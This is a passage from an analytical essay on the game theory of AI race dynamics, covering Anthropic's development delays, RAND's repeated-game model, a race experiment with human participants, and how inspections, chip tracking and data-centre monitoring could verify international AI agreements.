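Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt responsible practices that competitors then copy, partly because job candidates ask for them. He says this works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's example leads rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race to superintelligence. Rivals see Anthropic's new models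 as well as its new precautions, and the models may affect them more.

#### Too small a step?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its own AI, the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Häggström objects that Anthropic will not wait that long unless its competitors have to as well.

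Kydd's model partly supports starting small, because the first round should have low stakes when trust is low. But if the stakes are proportional to the number of days, a 14-day wait has less than a quarter of the stakes of a 60-day one. With the payoffs above and a one-in-three chance that the rival is trustworthy, stakes that low would not screen out an untrustworthy developer, which would complete the 14-day wait in the hope of exploiting the 60-day one.

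Häggström also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. Whether he is right depends on how much harm a single racer does. In the running example, one racer causes the full harm, so a developer that stops while its rival races loses 16 and prevents nothing. It should stop alone only if doing so would reduce the harm by more than 16. According to Dawn, Anthropic said in June that a pause by one lab would change "who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause. Its refusal to adopt the longer wait alone therefore doesn't prove that it is insincere, because a worried developer also has a limit on the losses it will accept.

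Anthropic's record gives its rivals reasons for both trust and doubt. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic may have given up a great commercial success. But the delay did not prevent the race, since OpenAI went ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, the company reasoned in part that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

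Anthropic could withdraw that pledge, but it can't take back a delay that has already happened. The delay is evidence of what the company wanted in November 2026, and that evidence will weaken as circumstances change. Rivals also have to know that the delay happened. Customers can see that a company has not released a model, but until embedded evaluators can confirm when Anthropic starts a training run or how it uses a finished model, rivals mostly have to take its word for it.

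### When rivals can respond

A single signal has to be costly because it must establish trust at once. If two developers deal with each other repeatedly, each can instead hold back for as long as the other does. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated play. In each round, both countries choose whether to hold back or race. If AGI arrives in that round, play ends and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise they choose again. Let p now be the probability that play continues, so AGI arrives in any given round with probability 1 − p.

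Suppose both countries hold back until one races, and then both race until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. Suppose also that each country sees a breach after one round and that development earns nothing before AGI arrives.

A country that breaks the agreement gets the first-mover gain g only if AGI arrives in that same round. If it does not, the rival starts racing too and the advantage is gone. But because both then race to the end, the shared harm c follows in either case. Restraint is therefore stable if

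c > (1 − p) × g.

If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, breaking the agreement brings an average gain of 1.6. At c = 10, breaking it also brings a harm of 10, so neither country does, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition also reduces the confidence a country needs in its rival to justify restraint. A country that wrongly trusts its rival holds back alone for only one round before it finds out, and it loses g only if AGI arrives in that round. If the rival will either follow the grim trigger or race from the start, a country should begin with restraint when its confidence that the rival will follow the grim trigger is above (1 − p) × g ÷ c.

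| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Average number of rounds | Harm above which restraint is stable | Confidence needed if c = 20 | Confidence needed if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.8 | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.6 | 8% | 16% |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 12 | 60% | No confidence is enough |
| 100% | 1 | 16 | 80% | No confidence is enough |

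The last row is the one-shot game. When an average of ten rounds remain, a country that puts the harm at 20 needs to be only 8 percent confident in its rival, compared with 80 percent in the one-shot game. None of the costly signals or conditional pledges discussed so far lowers the required confidence as much, unless a third party can enforce them. However, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race.

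The improvement comes entirely from countries' ability to respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one course at the start and keep to it until AGI arrives. If development earns nothing along the way, restraint is then stable only if c is greater than g, as in the one-shot game. Slow detection has a similar effect, because a racer can build its advantage for several rounds before its rival reacts.

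Permanent retaliation is also harsher than it needs to be. At c = 10, with a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, one round of retaliation is enough to deter a breach. AGI has a 19 percent chance of arriving during the breach or the round of shared racing that follows. The expected harm is 1.9, which is more than the 1.6 the country gains by racing first. A forgiving rule is safer when countries make mistakes, because under the grim trigger a single false alarm starts a permanent race.

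#### Profits along the way

AI companies earn money long before anyone builds AGI, and the RAND model includes a separate payoff for each round in which AGI does not arrive. When AGI is far off, these payoffs can matter more than the prize. Suppose each country earns 1 more per round when it races than when both hold back, whether or not the other country races too. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, an average of nine rounds pass without it. Restraint is then stable only if the harm c is above 10.6, instead of 1.6, so an agreement would collapse at c = 10.

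If restraint is more profitable, the effect is the opposite, and the countries would keep to it even if racing did no harm. For AI companies, either racing or restraint could be more profitable. Racing brings better products to market sooner, but it also means spending far more on chips and selling each model for only a few months before a better one replaces it.

### When the end is near

Once a country has built AGI, its rival can no longer retaliate by speeding up to take away the advantage. As AGI approaches, the chance that it arrives in the current round rises, and the developers move down the table. Two countries that put the harm at 10 could hold back for years and then break their agreement when that chance reaches 62.5 percent, since they would then gain as much from a breach as they would lose.

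Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know when their dealings will end. If two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round will be last, both will race in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. In the round before, neither has anything to lose by racing, because the other will race in the last round anyway. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start.

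Nobody will know in advance exactly when AGI will arrive, but restraint would still unravel if both countries knew when it would break down. Suppose both know that from next January AGI will have a 75 percent chance of arriving in each round. At c = 10, both will race from then on. In December, neither can deter the other by threatening to race in January, because it will race then anyway. Both therefore race in December, and by the same reasoning in November and every earlier round. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can help, because it leaves no particular round in which this reasoning has to start.

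The unravelling argument does not apply to an assurance game. At c = 20, shared restraint is stable even in the last round. The confidence each country needs in the other rises from a few percent to 80 percent as the end approaches. They can build some of it beforehand, since every round of restraint is evidence about the rival. But a sceptic that plans to break the agreement in the last round, when it matters most, would show the same restraint until then.

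Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive whether or not anyone is racing, but note that in practice this probability may change as knowledge builds up. If racing makes AGI come sooner, a breach is more tempting. For example, if racing raises the chance of AGI in that round from 10 to 20 percent, the average gain from a breach doubles to 3.2. A slower pace makes a breach less tempting because it leaves more rounds in which to respond.

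The companies' recent delays could be the start of such dealings. But each pause before November followed an incident at the company that paused, so those pauses may have nothing to do with what the rival did, even though they look like an exchange of concessions. Anthropic's latest delay is a better test. If its competitors spend the six weeks catching up, Anthropic can resume at full speed in January, having lost one round. If they slow down too, it has a reason to extend the delay.

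### A race in the laboratory

Retaliation deters a developer only if people respond to each other's moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han looked for such responses in the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each pair played two companies developing a technology, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

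| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe | Progress in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with how often that company had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players could see their rival's last move, earnings, risk and progress throughout.

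Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about equally often at the two risk levels, and they chose it often even when it could bring a 90 percent chance of losing everything. The researchers later added the 10 percent group to test whether a larger difference would appear at low risk.

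The strongest of the other patterns was that players tended to follow their rival. If two players were level and the first had just chosen Safe, the odds that the first would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 percent. A player's own previous move made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the rival's move and the state of the race. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

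Position in the race also seemed to matter. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, and those who were behind were more likely to. This result is less certain because it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices.

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60 percent, it was to begin with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 percent, it was to begin with Safe and then copy. The strategy that begins with Safe resembles the forgiving kind of retaliation that can sustain restraint in the RAND model. But two players who begin with Unsafe and then copy each other will never choose Safe,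 which is one way a race can continue after it has started.

The finding that people follow their rivals is suggestive, but the researchers had not predicted it, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. It also does not prove that one player's Unsafe move caused the next, since something earlier in the race might have caused both. Finally, the experiment differs from the running example, where the harm falls on both sides. A rival's Unsafe move could make a participant lose the prize and took 0.4 off their earnings in that round, but the setback it risked hurt only the rival.

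If developers do behave like these participants, a developer that expects its rival to match any acceleration has less reason to accelerate, but a single lapse can set off a race. Such a lapse is more likely when a company is falling behind, because it may speed up just to stay in contention. The leader may then respond as if its rival had broken an agreement.

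## How verification changes the game

Two countries can hold each other to an agreement only if each can see what the other is doing. *Verification* is any means of checking this without relying on the other side's word, such as satellites, sensors or inspections of data centres. It makes restraint more attractive because a country can learn whether its rival is racing and respond to a breach before losing much. A rival that expects such a response also has less to gain from cheating.

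The model by Abraham and colleagues does not include inspections. The calculations below add assumed detection rates to its payoffs, so they are illustrations, not RAND's results.

### What a clean inspection shows

Suppose c is 20 and a country thinks its rival is as likely to race as to hold back. It needs to be 80 percent confident that the rival will hold back, so it inspects before deciding. When the rival is holding back, the inspection raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

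Out of 200 cases like this, the rival is holding back in 100 and racing in 100. When the rival is holding back, 95 of the 100 inspections come back clean. If inspections detect racing 76 percent of the time, 24 of the 100 racing cases also come back clean. The rival is then holding back in 95 of the 119 clean cases, or 80 percent. If inspections detect much less than 76 percent of racing, a clean result can't give the country enough confidence.

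The required detection rate depends heavily on how much the country trusted its rival to begin with.

| Confidence before the inspection | Detection rate needed to reach 80% | Detection rate needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | None |
| 50% | 76% | None |
| 30% | 90% | 39% |
| 10% | 97% | 84% |

Several mediocre inspections can replace one good one. Two clean inspections that each detect 53 percent of cheating are enough to raise confidence from 50 to 80 percent, but only if they are independent. A second team that looks in the same places as the first will miss the same cheating.

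A cheater also chooses where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system with several tasks is only about as good as its weakest one. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centres but find only 30 percent of secret data centres, a rational cheater would build a secret one, and the system's detection rate would be about 30 percent.

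An inspection that finds no violations also shows only what the rival is doing, not why. A developer that wants shared restraint and one that fears getting caught look the same to an inspector, so confidence based on inspections may not last once the inspections end.

### Finding a racer in time

The other two effects depend on what happens after a breach. Let d be the probability that a country discovers its rival is racing and joins the race early enough to cancel the rival's advantage. If this happens, both get the payoff from shared racing.

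Racing alone now adds only (1 − d) × g to a country's expected prize, and holding back alone costs it the same reduced amount. The confidence threshold becomes

p* = (1 − d) × g ÷ c.

| Chance d of an answer in time | Race alone (c = 20) | Restrain alone (c = 20) | Threshold if c = 20 | Threshold if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 24 | 0.80 | Racing is dominant |
| 0.25 | 52 | 28 | 0.60 | Racing is dominant |
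| 0.50 | 48 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 41.6 | 38.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

When c = 20, a d of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, even though half of all attempts to cheat still succeed. In the earlier example of six developers, each would have to be 83 percent reliable instead of 96 percent.

At c = 10, any d above 0.375 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Talk and costly signals can't do this, because they leave the payoffs from racing and restraint unchanged. But when d is just above 0.375, a country still has to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint before restraint is its own better choice. Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium in every row of the table, so verification can make an agreement worth keeping without ensuring that the countries reach one.

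#### When only one side opens up

If only country 1 admits inspectors, each of the two effects applies to a different country. With c at 20 and d at 0.5, country 1 gets 48 instead of 56 if it races alone, which lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.57. Country 2 gets 32 instead of 24 if it holds back alone, which lowers its threshold to 0.67. Both thresholds therefore fall when one country admits inspectors, though by less than if both did.

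At c = 10, one-sided inspections fail because Country 2 can still get 66 by racing in secret against a restrained rival, so it races. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires inspections that reduce both countries' gain from cheating.

#### The response

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection, but the response to a violation matters as much. Suppose a country caught racing stops early enough to prevent any harm, and both sides return to restraint. At c = 10, the cheater gets 60 if its rival finds out and 66 if not, so it loses nothing by trying. To deter it, a penalty would have to be above 6 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 24 if they catch a fifth.

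Joining the race is a harsher response because it leaves the cheater with 50 instead of 60. It also hurts the responding country, but that country has little choice, since it would get only 34 if it kept holding back alone.

Even with verification, the threat to resume racing after a breach can be empty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development and shows that the victim of a breach will restart its own programme only if the position it recovers is worth the extra expense and danger. It may not be if two racers do much more harm than one. In the earlier game of chicken, where one racer causes a harm of 10 and two cause 30, the victim gets 34 by holding back and 30 by racing, so a cheater that knows this has no reason to fear being caught by inspectors.

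### The cost of delay

How quickly a country must discover a breach depends on how soon AGI might arrive. Let p again be the chance that a round of development passes without AGI. If a country needs k rounds to find a racer and respond, it responds in time only if AGI does not arrive in any of those rounds, so

d = p^k.

A delay of one round gives the same threshold as the repeated game with a grim trigger. The table shows the longest delay, in whole rounds, that still achieves a given result.

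| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Restraint becomes stable at c = 10 (d above 0.375) | Threshold falls to 0.4 or less at c = 20 (d at least 0.5) | Threshold falls to 0.2 or less at c = 20 (d at least 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | Not possible |

At c = 20, inspectors who need six months to find a secret project can halve the threshold if the chance of AGI is 10 percent a month, but they are far too slow if it is 25 percent. If racing brings AGI closer, the relevant chance is the one during a breach. At c = 10, a cheater that raises the monthly chance from 10 to 20 percent cuts the longest acceptable detection delay from nine months to four.

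A racer may also be discovered by luck, through a defector or a careless supplier. At c = 10, restraint is stable only if the chance of exposing a racer in any given round is above 7 percent when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round. The threshold rises to 20 percent when the chance of AGI arriving is 25 percent, and to 60 percent when it is 50 percent.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the *critical time*. In arms control, the critical time is often fairly steady, because the time needed to build a battleship changes little from year to year. Gan argues that in AI it shrinks during the agreement. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind the leader. If the leader paused, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up, because it advances largely by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap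 closes.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, however, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could advance. After one year a cheater could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

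These dates come from assumed growth rates, and Gan also assumes that the paused leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still reach the final capability level first, because the follower would have nobody left to copy. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the dates, because a pause that limits research but not chips leaves both sides better equipped to break it.

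### When inspectors are wrong

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has kept its word, and the more often countries honour an agreement, the weaker an alarm is as evidence of cheating. Suppose an inspection detects 76 percent of races and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest cases. A country that was 50 percent confident its rival would honour the agreement should expect 6 percent of alarms to be false. A country that was 95 percent confident should expect 56 percent to be false.

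False alarms also accumulate. If two honest countries are each inspected monthly with a 5 percent error rate, there is a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm would start a permanent race.

Let a be the chance that a false alarm turns shared restraint into shared racing. Honest behaviour then loses some of its advantage, and the threshold rises to

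p* = (1 − d) × g ÷ ((1 − a) × c).

When d is 0.5 and c is 10, the threshold is 0.8 without false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate a to 0.2 pushes the threshold to 1, and the agreement collapses. When c is 20, the same rate raises the threshold only from 0.4 to 0.5, but it also lowers the payoff from shared restraint from 60 to 56.

If each alarm leads to a new, independent inspection with the same error rates, and only two alarms in a row count as a finding, the chance of a false finding within a year drops from 71 to 6 percent. The detection rate also falls, from 76 to 58 percent, which would still be enough for stability at c = 10 if the response came in time. But the second inspection delays the response, and time may be short. Rothenstein and Zamir study this kind of problem in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, using a model in which the inspector can raise false alarms or miss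 violations, and loses more with each day a violation goes undiscovered.

False alarms can also make an inspector less willing to inspect. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers an inspector who loses something from each false alarm, for example through embarrassment or a diplomatic quarrel. If the other side always complied, the inspector would do better not to inspect. But if the inspector stopped inspecting, the other side would cheat. Complete compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when the inspector decides each time whether to inspect.

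Avenhaus finds that the problem disappears if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces in advance how sensitive the test will be. The inspector makes the test just sensitive enough that cheating is unprofitable, and accepts the resulting false alarms. This is an argument for writing the inspection rules into an AI treaty instead of making each inspection a political decision.

### Cheats who watch the inspectors

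Ordinary statistical tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the tester. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that inspection is different because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done. Inspectors also have limited resources, which they have to use strategically.

Melvin Dresher, who had helped devise the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, was one of the first people to study how verification changes the game. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections on, say, weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the inspected party can count the inspections. An inspection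 always catches a violation in the same period but never an earlier one.

In a simple example, an inspector can visit once a year, in either the first half or the second. A cheater gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always came in the same half, the cheater would commit the violation in the other, so the inspector has to choose the half at random.

The inspector should visit in the first half only one time in three, rather than half the time. After a first-half visit, the cheater knows that the second half is safe, whereas saving the visit for later keeps cheating risky all year. With these odds, cheating at once gives the cheater an average of 1/3 (a two-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-three chance of losing 1). Waiting, and cheating in the second half only if the inspector has already come, also gives an average of 1/3.

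Announcing the odds makes a large difference if a violation harms the inspector even when it is caught. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one. If both sides choose without an announcement, the formulas imply that the inspected party cheats at some point in 78 percent of years. If the inspector publicly commits to the one-in-three rule, using a device the other side can check, the inspected party stays honest as long as a visit may still come. It cheats only after the inspector has used up the visit, which happens in 33 percent of years.

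A treaty that allowed a fixed number of data-centre visits a year would have the same weakness, since a developer could start a forbidden training run after the year's last visit. If visits were instead drawn at random each week, with no limit on the total, the developer could never be sure it was safe from inspection. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where a violation would be more profitable, and that violations will tend to concentrate there too, so visits should not be spread equally across sites.

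Dresher's game also assumes that the inspector knows what there is to inspect. Random visits to declared sites do not detect violations at undeclared ones.

### Why countries refuse inspectors

Rivals rarely agree to inspections, which is odd if inspections can do so much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They think the obstacle is that inspectors see more than whether a country is complying. For example, a visit to check a base for banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

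Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If every inspection that would deter cheating also reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

To add this conflict to the running example, suppose inspectors bring home secrets that help their own country if it later races alone. The value of those secrets adds to the country's gain from racing, while better detection reduces that gain. The leak values in this table are invented.

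| Chance d of an answer in time | Remaining gain from racing, (1 − d) × g | Value of leaked secrets | Total gain from racing | Total if better methods halve the leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Restraint is stable only if the total gain is less than the shared harm. At c = 10 with the original leaks, no level of inspection in the table makes restraint stable, because light inspections leave cheating too attractive and thorough ones reveal too much. If better methods halve the leaks, restraint is stable at any d of 0.5 or more. At c = 20, every level works, but with the original leaks the threshold is lowest at d = 0.5, and perfect detection is no better than none.

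#### Three histories

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on several attempts at arms control. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. But the sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The CIA was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt, which led to the war of 2003. An AI developer that turns inspectors away may likewise be hiding a secret project or just protecting confidential information.

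Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could see a battleship under construction, and building one took years, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only close inspection could reveal the switch. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have shown France how weak British defences were.

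The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that they could not accept this themselves. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

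These cases show that transparency and security can conflict, but not how often the conflict is decisive. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in two centuries, but that figure doesn't show what share of the races safer inspections would have prevented.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* places the main obstacle earlier, arguing that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can worry about enforcing it. In the running example, this corresponds to a very low c, where better inspections would not yet help the countries. An analysis in War on the Rocks gives more reason for hope, finding that rivals have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones and that people often misjudge the effects of violations.

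#### Why AI may be a hard case

Katzke and Futerman apply the theory to AI. Arms control is most likely to succeed when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the armed forces use it separately from everything else. AI in general meets neither condition, so they expect attempts to control all of it to fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

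In AI, the secrets that inspectors might see are often what developers are competing for. Someone who steals a battleship plan still needs years to build the ship, but copying a set of model weights could erase a lead at once. In the running example, each percentage point in the chance of being first is worth 0.8. With d at 0.5 and c at 10, leaks worth more than 2.5 percentage points of that chance would be enough to undo the agreement.

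*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) observes that many of the ideal technical tools for checking an AI agreement do not exist yet, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* likewise argues that on-site inspectors who could question staff would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. Both may well be right about detection, but Coe and Vaynman would expect countries to refuse the extra access. Better tools are therefore valuable partly because they let inspectors check compliance while seeing less.

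Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the conflict. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether each side was complying, although spies can get into such a body, as happened in Iraq. Better sensors could let countries check from outside, as satellites did for the first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. Open societies also have fewer secrets to protect, which helps the United States more than China and might make China the more reluctant partner.

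### How much verification is enough

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter. Avenhaus derives a simple rule for an inspector who makes no false accusations. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection is greater than

gain if undetected ÷ (gain if undetected + loss if detected).

A public transport passenger who doesn't pay saves the fare, so if the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 is enough. In the running example at c = 10, a successful cheater gains 6 and one whose cheating provokes a race loses 10. The rule then gives 6 ÷ (6 + 10) = 0.375, as found earlier. With Gan's assumed payoffs, it gives 0.32.

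On this basis, Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification is impossible but also unnecessary. Wagman, who has worked on international efforts against money laundering, wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that compliance becomes the rational choice. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification would similarly make agreements more stable by preventing a defector from building a large lead.

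But a level of detection that deters a rational rival gives little protection against one that cheats anyway. At Gan's minimum, 68 percent of secret attempts would succeed. Keeping that figure below 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, this would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement, so both would prefer the race. The most monitoring they would pay for at the start of the pause would catch about half of all attempts.

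The cost of monitoring also limits how long an agreement can last. As the response window shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, which becomes too expensive after about 19 months in Gan's example. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If each side also commits to safety research that the other can verify, cooperation becomes more valuable and the 19-month limit rises to about 25 months. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Including the harm from exposing secrets, which Gan's figures leave out, would shorten them further.

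Countries can also reduce the verification they need by choosing what to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Between the world wars, navies could miss small excesses in a ship's tonnage but could detect any excess large enough to change the balance of power.

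The equivalent question for AI is how much a developer could gain from the largest project it could hide. In the running example, full-scale racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If inspectors are sure to notice any project that adds more than 10 points, the gain from secret racing falls from 16 to 8. At c = 10, that would make restraint stable, provided even a small project risks the full harm. If a project half the size does only half the harm, a developer still gains 8 and loses 5, so it will cheat as much as it can hide, and verification will limit the size of the breach but not prevent it.

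## What can be checked in AI development today

The size of the project a developer could hide depends on what outsiders can see, which varies greatly from one promise to another. Satellites can photograph a data centre that a company promised not to build, but evidence that a company broke a promise not to use AI to design better AI would be in its private records.

In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues). The paper examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "we will develop AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check, so a developer could instead claim that "no training run at this site used more than a stated amount of computing power".

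Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches. Oversight relies on people, such as auditors and inspectors. Proof-based verification relies on technical evidence about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification relies on the chips and data centres that the computation needs. They add that the methods vary in maturity and that rivals will need more research and testing to find arrangements both can accept. The table applies these ideas to six kinds of claim, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

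| Claim about | What a checker observes | Secrets at risk | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and size of data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | Few | In use |
| Number of chips | Sales records, counts on site, signals from chips | Suppliers and the scale of secret government computing | Records in use; location checks at an early stage |
| Training or serving | Network traffic, power use | Customer demand, size of models | Prototypes and proposals |
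| Size of a training run | Running time, logs, samples of the calculation | Training methods | Self-reporting in use; independent proof proposed |
| Use of AI for AI research | Access records, staff, identity of the model | Research plans | Outside evaluators in a few companies; technical tools in development |
| Algorithmic progress | Papers, code, experiments, staff | Almost everything a developer wants to protect | Proposals |

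### Buildings and chips

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. Satellite images show the cooling equipment that removes this heat, along with the substations that supply the power. An analyst can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that uses 100 megawatts holds about 50,000 chips.

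Researchers without official access already estimate the size of foreign data centres. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Large sites also take many months to build, so a government that watches for them gets plenty of warning. Small sites and converted factories are harder to spot, and photographs can't show what the chips inside a site are computing.

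*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classifies ten methods by the cooperation they require. Methods such as satellite imaging need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, so a government can use them before any agreement exists. Inspections need that country's permission, and other methods need rules about AI hardware.

Scher and Thiergart think it is better to track chips than to hunt for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so authorities could count the chips as they leave the factory and compare the total with what inspectors find. Suppose a country has received a million chips and inspectors find 970,000. The other 30,000 may have broken down or may be in a secret project. Even if the records were 99 percent accurate, 10,000 chips could go missing without anyone noticing. The count also has to include chips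 bought before the tracking began and chips that China makes for itself, which outsiders can't count reliably without access to its factories.

Response times can also help to verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away, but nothing can make it seem closer unless someone has stolen its signing key. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that uses such delays. Scher and Thiergart caution that location checks may reveal only a chip's general location. The checks could show that a chip has left the country, but somebody would still have to visit a building to count the chips there.

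### What the chips are doing

A developer can switch a data centre from answering users' requests to training a new model much faster than it can build another data centre. Checks on how a developer uses its data centres therefore have to work faster than searches for new ones.

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results and work in step. When chips serve a model, small groups can work separately. Devices that measure network traffic or power use could tell training from serving without reading any messages, although the patterns might reveal how many customers a company has or how large its models are.

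Traffic patterns are becoming a less useful way to distinguish training from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and then learns from the successful ones. Producing the attempts looks much like serving customers, so an inspector who relied on traffic patterns could mistake a large part of a training run for customer use.

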